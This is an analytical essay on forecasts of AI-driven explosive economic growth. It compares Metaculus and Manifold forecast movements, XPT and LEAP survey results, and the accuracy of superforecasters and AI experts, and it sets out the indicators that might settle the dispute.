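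The median forecast of the century's fastest year has barely moved, but the upper quartile fell from 76 percent growth in February 2025 to 30 percent that November and 29 percent in Metaculus' August 2026 reading. The same interpolation as before puts the chance of a year above 30 percent growth at just under 25 percent, down from about 37. The median forecast for 2047 also fell, and now implies growth of 5.3 percent a year from 2025, down from 5.8. Near-term forecasts, by contrast, rose. The median for Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* went up by 0.6 percentage points in seven months.

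Manifold's prices can't show how forecasts have moved, because there is only one dated price for each deadline. The market for 2035 was at 25 percent in May 2025 (44 traders), and the market for 2043 was at 45 percent in July (30 traders). The 20-point difference doesn't show that forecasts rose over those two months, because the markets have different deadlines.

### When a forecast moves and nobody changes their mind

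A probability with a fixed deadline should fall as the deadline approaches, if nothing happens. In October 2024, 149 Metaculus users gave a 20 percent chance that the U.S. economy would grow more than 8.7 percent in some year before 2030. By June 2026, with 156 forecasters, the chance was 12 percent. Five calendar years had been open at the start, 2025 to 2029. By June 2026 the first had passed without a record, and 2026 was unlikely to produce one, so three were left. With the same chance in every year, the forecast should have become

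$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^{3/5} \approx 12.5 \text{ percent}$$

The approaching deadline can explain the whole fall without any change of opinion. The effect is much smaller for distant deadlines. A year without a boom should have lowered the probability that Caplan loses by less than one percentage point, and the probability of a doubling before 2050 by about one point. The 2050 probability rose instead, which the deadline can't explain.

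Forecasts of when a boom will arrive drift later as time passes, because each year without one removes the probability that forecasters had placed on that year. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that the first year of 30 percent growth would come by December 2035. Over the next four months, that date moved to August 2038, and the median moved almost five years later. The passage of time would explain only about one year of the median's move, even if forecasters had spread the 25 percent evenly over the period to 2035.

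New participants can move a Metaculus forecast substantially because the site gives recent forecasts so much weight. Between February and November 2025, the number of people forecasting growth in the century's fastest year rose from 46 to 51, and the crowd's probability that it would exceed 30 percent fell from 37 percent to about 25 percent. If all the forecasts were active, the newest five carried about a third of the weight. If those five came from newcomers who thought such growth practically impossible, they could have caused the whole fall without any of the original 46 changing their forecasts.

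The weights can change even without newcomers. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that resubmits a user's old forecast as a new one. On a question with 43 forecasts, the oldest has about 0.03 percent of the weight. If its owner presses the button, it becomes the newest and has more than 8 percent, so the median can move even though nobody has changed their forecast.

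Old forecasts can also expire, by default after a tenth of a question's lifetime. That is only about 11 months for WilliamKiely's question, which opened in October 2020 and closes in January 2030. If the limit applied to old forecasts, many of those behind the 34 percent in December 2024 no longer counted by October 2025, and the rise to 43 percent could have happened without anyone raising a forecast. The single extra forecaster would have had less than 6 percent of the weight. For the question about the century's fastest year, the limit is eight years, so expiry is unlikely to have caused the thinner tail.

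Some apparent movement is just noise from a small group. Two December 2024 readings of Metaculus' Caplan question each had 37 forecasters, but the middle half of forecasts ran from 80 to 91 percent in one and from 75 to 92 percent in the other. The median time from AGI to a year with output 25 percent above its previous peak also fluctuates, so any two neighbouring readings could be mistaken for a trend. From October 2024 to July 2026 it went from 3.4 years to 4.0, 4.2, 3.4, 4.1 and back to 3.4, with between 63 and 69 forecasters in the readings that give a count.

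Changes to the site can mislead as well. When Metaculus rewrote its software, it added graphs that zoom in on part of a question's history. On a two-month graph, a forecast date that moves by only half a year can appear to climb steeply. A switch from medians to means would be more misleading. In October 2024, the mean was 52 percent on the human-level AI question, five points below the median, and 24 percent on the U.S. record question, four points above the median. Switching then would have made the first line drop and the second rise.

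### Did growth forecasts follow AI forecasts?

Metaculus' best-known AI question is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Fewer people forecast on its *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023). Longterm Wiki summarises transformative AI in that question as AI that compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years, whereas the XPT survey's definition referred only to growth. The table compares the median dates from both Metaculus questions with the forecast date of the first year of 30 percent growth.

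| Reading | First general AI | Transformative AI | First year above 130 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | – | – |
| February 2025 | April 2030 (1,499) | – | – |
| July 2025 | – | June 2037 (155) | October 2050 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 (about 1,800) | May 2042 (163) | January 2055 (114) |
| February 2026 | April 2033 (about 1,800) | May 2040 (169) | October 2059 (114) |
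| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | – |
| July–October 2026 | November 2030 (about 1,900) | – | – |

The 2022 figure is from Hadshar. The record of growth forecasts begins after the ten-year shift towards an earlier AGI, so we can't tell from these readings whether growth forecasts shifted too.

The forecast dates for transformative AI and explosive growth both moved later between July and October 2025, the first by almost five years and the second by a little over four. By February 2026, the date for transformative AI had moved two years earlier again, but the date for explosive growth had moved almost five years later. There is no later reading of the growth date. Forecasts of the century's fastest year run to August 2026, and they show no recovery in the tail while the AGI date moved from 2033 back to 2030.

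The movements in the AGI forecasts probably reflect real changes of mind, because the crowd and named individuals both changed direction twice. New forecasters could also have shifted the crowd's median. About 300 people joined the general AI question between February and October 2025. In a pool of 1,800 active forecasts, the newest 300 carry about 98 percent of the weight, so newcomers alone could have moved the median by three years. Metaculus (2025) reported daily records for new forecasters early that year, when more than 17,000 people registered for a single contest. But individuals moved the same way as the crowd. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which tracks individuals rather than averages to avoid the effect of newcomers, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their AGI dates later during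 2025. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a further slight shortening, though the group had also revised its model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the cleanest evidence that forecasters changed their minds. The institute asked LEAP's members in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, newcomers can't account for the rise. But about three quarters of them stayed within one point of their first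 answer. Of the rest, more went up than down (15 percent of participants against 11 percent).

Despite the title, that comparison is about AI's importance, and the institute gives no earlier AGI dates to compare with these. The median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median chance of that was 80 percent in each group. Without that assumption, the experts' date for a 50 percent chance of AGI is nearer 2058, the year by which AGI has a 62.5 percent chance if it arrives this century (62.5 percent of 80 percent is 50 percent).

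A higher score for AI's importance also doesn't necessarily imply faster growth. Electricity scores 8, yet American output per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year as electricity spread. A forecaster can therefore raise AI's score from that of credit cards to that of electricity without changing a growth forecast of 2.5 percent.

### What keeps the two apart

If the forecast date for AGI moves earlier and the date for explosive growth doesn't, forecasters must have become less confident that a boom will follow AGI, come to expect a longer delay before it, or lowered their expectations of the first system called AGI. Metaculus has a question relevant to each of these explanations.

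There is no sign in the conditional forecast that people came to doubt the link. It was 58 percent in October 2025, although there is no reading from 2026, when the dates diverged. There is no trend in the expected wait either. Metaculus' median was 3.35 years in July 2026, practically the same as in October 2024. But its median for annual growth in the five years after AGI fell from 9.5 to 7.4 percent between June 2025 and the second half of 2026, and the upper quartile halved, from 23.3 to 11.6 percent.

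That pattern is consistent with forecasters expecting less from the first AGI. The AGI question is only about when somebody will devise, test and announce a system, and a system could pass the tests years before firms reorganise around it. As AI gets closer to passing, forecasters can picture such a system more concretely, and it may look less like a complete replacement for human workers than the AGI they imagined in 2024. The higher forecast for growth in 2030 also fits, because it suggests users expect AI to help the economy soon without pushing growth past its old limits.

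This is only a plausible reading, because the evidence comes from 35 people with active forecasts, and the newest seven forecasts carry just over half the weight. The median rose from 6.0 percent in June 2026 to 7.4 percent a few months later, with no change in the number of forecasters.

The Caplan question needs less explaining. Suppose a boom before 2043 requires AGI by the start of 2039, about four years earlier. Metaculus users gave that about a 75 percent chance in February 2025 and about 62 percent in October 2025. To keep the chance of a boom at 15 percent, the chance that one follows in time must have risen a little:

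$$0.15 \approx 0.75 \times 0.20 \approx 0.62 \times 0.24$$

A shift from 20 to 24 percent is far too small to detect among about 40 forecasters, so the steady 85 percent for Caplan does not prove that they ignored the news about AI.

### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

The two superforecaster figures, 2.75 percent in 2022 and 0.4 percent in the 2025–26 survey, do not establish a decline because they are probabilities of different events. The 2022 figure is for world growth above 15 percent in a single year by 2100, and the later one is for U.S. growth averaging above 10 percent in the late 2040s. Neither event implies the other. A world boom in 2080 would count only for the first, and U.S. growth of 11 percent a year from 2045 to 2050 might count only for the second.

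Both numbers could easily reflect the same opinion. If the 2.75 percent is spread over time in line with the superforecasters' own AGI forecasts, only about 0.75 percentage points fall before 2051, and some of those booms would be over by 2045 or too brief to lift a five-year average above 10 percent. The figures could also miss a rise in the superforecasters' probabilities, because the survey's bell curves cut off part of the tail and the questions stopped at 2050. In addition, the 2022 number is a median while the later one is a pooled average, and the two groups were not the same people.

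The comparison does limit how far opinion can have moved. If the typical superforecaster had come to see a one-in-four chance of a boom running through the late 2040s, the 90th percentiles they gave in 2026 would have been above 10 percent growth. In LEAP, the superforecasters' median 90th percentile was 5 percent. So they had not converged on the odds that Metaculus users give, but the probability they assign to explosive growth this century could have doubled or halved without showing up in this comparison.

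The institute asked superforecasters the same growth question in the tournament and again in a follow-up survey that closed in February 2023, and their median barely changed. This is the only time it has asked them an identical growth question twice.

Superforecasters do seem to have raised their forecasts for AGI itself. In 2022 their median chance that Nick Bostrom would have declared AGI to exist by 2050 was 20.5 percent. In 2026 they gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2047 if it does, which implies a little over 40 percent by 2050. The definition has changed, and a majority of the LEAP panel now decides whether AGI exists, so the doubling only suggests that their views have shifted. The same calculation gives about 40 percent for experts in 2026, slightly below the 45.5 percent from the XPT's experts in 2022, but the two expert groups have different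 backgrounds, which could explain the gap.

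## Judge the forecasters: why superforecasters and experts differ, and who has been right

Superforecasters give explosive growth lower odds than AI experts do because they expect AGI to come later and doubt that it would speed up growth as much. Since 2022, AI has advanced faster than either group expected, but the superforecasters were further off, which supports the experts' view of when AGI will arrive. AGI's effect on growth remains untested. World growth has stayed near 3 percent a year, but hardly anyone in either group expected a boom this early.

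### AGI's arrival and its effect on growth

In the XPT's follow-up survey, participants estimated the chances of AGI and TAI by 2070. The survey defined TAI by growth above 15 percent. If only AGI can produce such growth, dividing the chance of TAI by the chance of AGI gives the chance of that growth by 2070 if AGI exists by then. The table does this with the medians Hadshar reports.

| Group | AGI by 2070 | TAI by 2070 | TAI divided by AGI |
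|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13 percent | 3.75 percent | 29 percent |
| All experts | 25 percent | 16 percent | 64 percent |
| Domain experts (AI) | 20 percent | 15 percent | 75 percent |

The experts thought TAI 4.3 times as likely as the superforecasters did. That gap is the product of a factor of 1.9 for AGI's arrival and a factor of 2.2 for its effect on growth. For the AI specialists the factors are 1.5 and 2.6, so they differed from the superforecasters more about AGI's effect on growth than about its arrival.

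Dividing the median TAI forecast by the median AGI forecast can mislead, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three people give AGI a 10, 20 and 90 percent chance, and TAI a 9, 2 and 10 percent chance, respectively. The medians are 20 percent for AGI and 9 percent for TAI, which suggests a 45 percent chance of TAI given AGI. But the three people's own ratios are 90, 10 and 11 percent, so the median ratio is only 11 percent.

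The result also depends on which growth answer goes on top. The AI specialists gave only 5 percent to the same growth by 2100, and 5 divided by 20 is 25 percent. The same sum for superforecasters, 3 divided by 13, gives 23 percent. On those answers the two groups agree about what AGI would do, and only its arrival separates them. (Both ratios are too high if some of the growth would follow an AGI that arrives after 2070.)

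The tournament's own questions suggest instead that almost the whole gap comes from disagreement about AGI's effect on growth. Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, at 75 and 85 percent. Dividing their median probabilities of explosive growth, 2.75 and 19 percent, by those figures gives 4 and 22 percent conditional on AGI. Bostrom might recognise a system as AGI well before it could replace human labour cheaply, and an AGI that arrives in 2095 leaves little time for a boom.

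A later study of AI risk found a similar pattern. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Karger describes 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for their opposing views. The worried group and the sceptics both thought very capable AI was likely this century, but they disagreed enormously about what would happen next. The worried group gave an 88 percent chance, and the sceptics 90 percent, that AI would outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the worried group put the chance of human extinction from AI by then at about 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent.

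### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

To examine this question, Karger and colleagues split the total variance of the economists' growth forecasts in their 2025–26 survey into four parts. They used two scenarios, one with rapid AI progress by 2030 and one covering all slower progress.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | Late 2020s | Late 2040s |
|---|---|---|
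| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The rest is disagreement, nearly all of it about how a given level of AI would affect growth.

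The economists' growth forecasts differ more because they disagree about the effects of rapid progress than because they disagree about its likelihood. The middle half of economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 percent, a range of 13 points. The economists' median growth forecast for the late 2020s was 3.3 percent under rapid progress, about one point higher than under slower progress, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. But when they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

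So the result depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would add only about a point to growth. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring 30 percent growth, the same 13 points would change expected growth by more than three and a half points. The decomposition describes what divides these economists from each other, but it is much weaker evidence about what divides them from people who expect explosive growth.

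The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists differed most about the slow one, with the middle half giving it a probability of 17 to 60 percent. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two people who differ only about AI progress in the 2030s would appear to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues concede that two people may have pictured different AI under the same label, but they think this mattered little, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in thinking and slower in robotics.

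Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, concluded the opposite from a collection of published forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The contrast in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* supports him, because the two economists it compares could accept each other's calculations and still disagree about AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18 percent a year, enough to multiply output fivefold over the same period. Acemoglu judges that most tasks now exposed to AI are of low value or hard to automate reliably, whereas Korinek models an economy that already has AGI.

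Both findings can be true. Economists who publish forecasts choose their own assumptions about AI, so their numbers differ partly because those assumptions do. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same description of AI, which removed much of that difference and left the disagreement about its economic effects. The economists, AI experts and superforecasters in their survey gave similar odds of rapid AI progress, but the AI experts thought growth above 10 percent was about twice as likely if it happened as the other two groups did.

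### The case for low odds

People who give explosive growth a few percent chance usually start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. World economic growth has never reached 15 percent in any year on record, and electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

How low a base rate is depends on how far back one counts. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely, gives the probability of at least one success in the next m years after n years without any:

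$$P = \frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

Based on the 61 years of annual world data up to 2021, the chance of a year of 15 percent growth in the following 78 years is 56 percent, which hardly any sceptic would accept. If the record is extended to the past 2,000 years, and no year in it saw such growth, the chance falls to just under 4 percent, close to the superforecasters' answer. The longer record includes many centuries without modern science or industry, so part of the dispute is whether it is the right comparison.

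The sceptics in the XPT also drew a base rate from past forecasts about AI. According to the team summaries in Hadshar, AI had missed predicted dates before, enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil had been too optimistic, and experts generally overestimate how fast their own field will progress. Some participants expected that reaching AGI would take a breakthrough beyond today's methods. Others noted that most human behaviour has never been digitised, so there is no data on it to train a model.

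Even a very capable AI then has to spread through the economy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a "patient" camp that thinks unreliable output and the difficulty of reorganising firms will slow adoption significantly. Superforecasters seem to lean this way. Under rapid AI progress, their median forecast in the 2025–26 survey was that generative AI would assist 33 percent of American work hours in 2050, compared with 62 percent for economists and 60 percent for AI experts. Slow adoption can't fully explain low growth forecasts, though, because the economists expected nearly twice as much AI use as the superforecasters but slightly less growth.

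### The case for high odds

People who give explosive growth a much higher chance think these comparisons leave out what is new about AI. An electric motor needed engineers to install it, managers to redesign the factory and workers to run the line. AI that can do all the work people do could do those jobs itself, and research as well. On this view, electricity spread slowly mostly because skilled human time was scarce, and AI would relieve that shortage.

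Participants who expected AGI early pointed out that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones ahead of expert predictions. They also cited the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained with more computing power will get to AGI without another theoretical breakthrough. They believed the rate of progress had really changed, while the sceptics treated the recent advances as the latest round of hype.

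Much of the dispute about growth is therefore about whether AI can speed up its own adoption. If it can redesign a firm's work, build and run factories and handle the paperwork, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast it will spread. That history is a good guide if people must still approve each change, sign the contracts and bear the liability, because adoption will then move at the speed of people and institutions. Benchmark scores can't settle this question, and neither can growth models, which take the answer as an input.

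### Who was in each group

The XPT's experts were an unrepresentative sample of people who know about AI, and their forecasts of explosive growth were probably higher than those of the field as a whole. Of these experts, 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The movement looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest risks of the century. The experts would therefore have met the arguments for explosive growth more often than other AI researchers.

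That doesn't make them wrong, since some may have joined because they had studied the arguments and been convinced. It also can't explain the entire gap. For the 2025–26 survey, Karger and colleagues randomly selected research and engineering staff at AI companies. Few of those invited took part, but as a group the AI experts again expected faster growth than the superforecasters did.

Superforecasters were selected for their forecasting accuracy. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent in one year of a tournament that the U.S. intelligence agencies ran, and the rest earned it on a public site, Good Judgment Open. Later research found that their advantage in geopolitical forecasting lasted several years. The skill is real, but they showed it on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. The status quo usually holds over such periods, so a forecaster who slightly underrates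 sudden change loses few points. Nobody has yet observed how superforecasters do on questions about the next 20 or 80 years.

One filter favours people who take radical change from AI seriously, and the other favours people who have done well by expecting little change. It would be a mistake to discount only one group's forecasts for selection bias.

### The record so far

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the XPT's questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median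 participant.

The groups were not equally accurate on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. The first three rows cover language models' scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent | 2.3 |
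| Score on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent | 2.5 |

Both groups thought these outcomes unlikely, but the experts gave each one a higher probability. The four outcomes are far from independent, because they all followed from language models improving faster than expected. If we count them as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI by a factor of perhaps 2 to 4. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

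Reviews disagree about whether experts or superforecasters did worse in an earlier series of contests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began asking for forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups' forecasts were too low, the superforecasters' by the widest margin, and only the machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The contests are therefore good evidence that both groups were too cautious about AI, but not of which was worse. The 2026 review also ranks the Metaculus crowd among the best calibrated, which counts in favour of Metaculus' AI forecasts, but its growth forecasts come from smaller groups of users and remain untested.

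On climate technology, both groups erred in the other direction and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 4.50 dollars and the experts' was 3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions. The experts specialized in climate, not AI, but their larger errors are relevant to forecasts of explosive growth, which requires the physical deployment of factories, power plants and robots as well as software.

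The AI results bear mainly on when AGI arrives, which is only one part of a growth forecast. If the superforecasters accepted the experts' 25 percent for AGI by 2070 but kept their own 29 percent for growth given AGI, their chance of TAI would rise from 3.75 to about 7 percent, still less than half the experts' 16. Even if they became certain of AGI by 2070, it would rise only to 29 percent.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two mechanical rules on the 38 questions, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. The median forecast of the XPT's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it beat only the no-change rule, and not clearly. For economic growth, both rules predict about 3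 percent a year indefinitely, so they would score very well until the first year of a boom but give no warning of it.

The most accurate participants did not share a view of the long run. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the main risks to humanity by 2100. It did not make this comparison for growth, but there is no obvious reason why growth would be different. With only 38 questions, the comparison could also have missed a modest link, so the result leaves open whether the better forecasters will turn out to be right about 2100.

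### Growth has stayed ordinary

AI has advanced faster than forecasters predicted, but economic growth has not exceeded their forecasts. World growth is still a little above 3 percent a year, and the IMF expects 3.4 percent in 2027, according to ABC News. For the United States, where AI investment is largest, the IMF expects 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027. These rates are close to those before ChatGPT.

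Growth can look more exciting in single quarters. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows annualised U.S. growth of 0.1 percent at the start of 2025, 4 percent in the next quarter, 0.2 percent at the end of that year and 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis had first put the last figure at 3.4 percent. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites running estimates of about 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter. A forecaster who raised the odds of explosive growth after every strong quarter would have had to lower them again a few months later.

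Investment was one of the main reasons growth accelerated in the third quarter. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive, so strong growth during a building boom is weak evidence that AI is relieving the bottlenecks. The IMF's forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

Ordinary growth supports the sceptics only slightly, because nearly everyone in the 2025–26 survey, including the AI experts, expected ordinary growth in the late 2020s. It does count against those who thought that AI able to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would soon lift growth well above its usual range. AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025, and by late 2026 there was no sign of such a rise.

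### How little a quiet year teaches

A further year without a boom hardly changes the balance between the XPT's two growth forecasts. At constant hazard rates of about 0.036 percent a year for the superforecasters and 0.27 percent for the experts, both views make a quiet year almost certain, and the ratio of their probabilities for it is

$$\frac{e^{-0.00036}}{e^{-0.0027}} \approx 1.002$$

Someone who started with even odds between the two views would now give the superforecasters' view a 50.06 percent chance of being right. If the hazard instead follows the forecasters' AGI dates, the likelihood ratio for a year before 2030 is even smaller, about 1.0008.

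Waiting longer helps surprisingly little. If no boom came in all 78 years, the odds in favour of the superforecasters' view would gradually rise by a factor of only 0.9725 / 0.81, or 1.2, which would turn a 50 percent probability into 55 percent. The experts never said that a boom was likely, so its absence would be only weak evidence against them. A single year of growth above 15 percent would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by a factor of 19 / 2.75, or about 7.

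Bolder forecasts are easier to test. Manifold's traders gave a 45 percent chance to 30 percent growth before 2043. If that date passes without such growth, the odds favoring the superforecasters' view over the traders' will rise by a factor of about 1.8.

More questions would help only if they were about similar events. Suppose the true probability of each event is 19 percent, and one forecaster always says 19 percent while another always says 2.75 percent. It would take roughly 100 questions with independent outcomes to show reliably, using Brier scores, that the first forecaster was better, but there is only one world economy and one century to test them on.

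### What would separate the views sooner

Other evidence will arrive well before 2100. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the full expert group gave it 3 percent. A "yes" would therefore favour the experts by a factor of 3, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.97, or 1.02, which is about as much evidence as nine quiet years of growth data. The institute will also score forecasts of labour force participation in rich countries and of the share of U.S. output that comes from software and information services.

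Watching how much people use AI and what they get from it helps us learn about AGI's effect on growth. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States from the 2025–26 survey, with growth rates as five-year averages.

| Indicator | Recent value | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35 percent (2024) | 10.1 percent | 24.2 percent |
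| AI's share of electricity use | 1 percent (2024) | 4.0 percent | 7.4 percent |
| Growth in output per hour worked | 1.9 percent a year (2025) | 2.0 percent a year | 3.2 percent a year |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0 percent a year (2025) | 1.2 percent a year | 2.0 percent a year |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5 percent (2025) | 54.3 percent | 52.0 percent |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and more machines can't explain, so a boom in data-centre construction affects it less than GDP. The rows are more informative together than separately. If AI assisted a quarter of all work hours by 2030 and total factor productivity still grew at 1 percent a year, the case for bottlenecks would be much stronger, because slow adoption could no longer explain the low growth. If use stayed near 10 percent and productivity growth doubled anyway, a small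 amount of AI use would be having a large effect, and the chance of an economic boom should rise. High electricity use with little change in the other rows would suggest that companies had built computing capacity faster than customers found uses for it.

These indicators may still persuade few people. In the study of 22 sceptics and worried forecasters, participants said how they would revise their views if particular events happened by 2030. They expected the answer to the most useful question to close only about one point of the 25-point gap between the two groups. Karger concluded that they disagreed mainly about the long run and how fragile the world is. Unlike extinction, though, explosive growth might give a gradual warning that both sides would accept. Unless the take-off is very abrupt, growth would have to pass 5 and then 10 percent before it reached 15 or 30.

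U.S. growth above 5 percent is therefore a useful marker if it lasts for several years and doesn't follow a slump, but even people who take explosive growth seriously may not expect it soon. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Ege Erdil's median date for growth above 5 percent as 2055 to 2060, although he and Besiroglu gave explosive growth even odds this century. On that timetable, another 30 years of ordinary growth wouldn't count much against his forecast.
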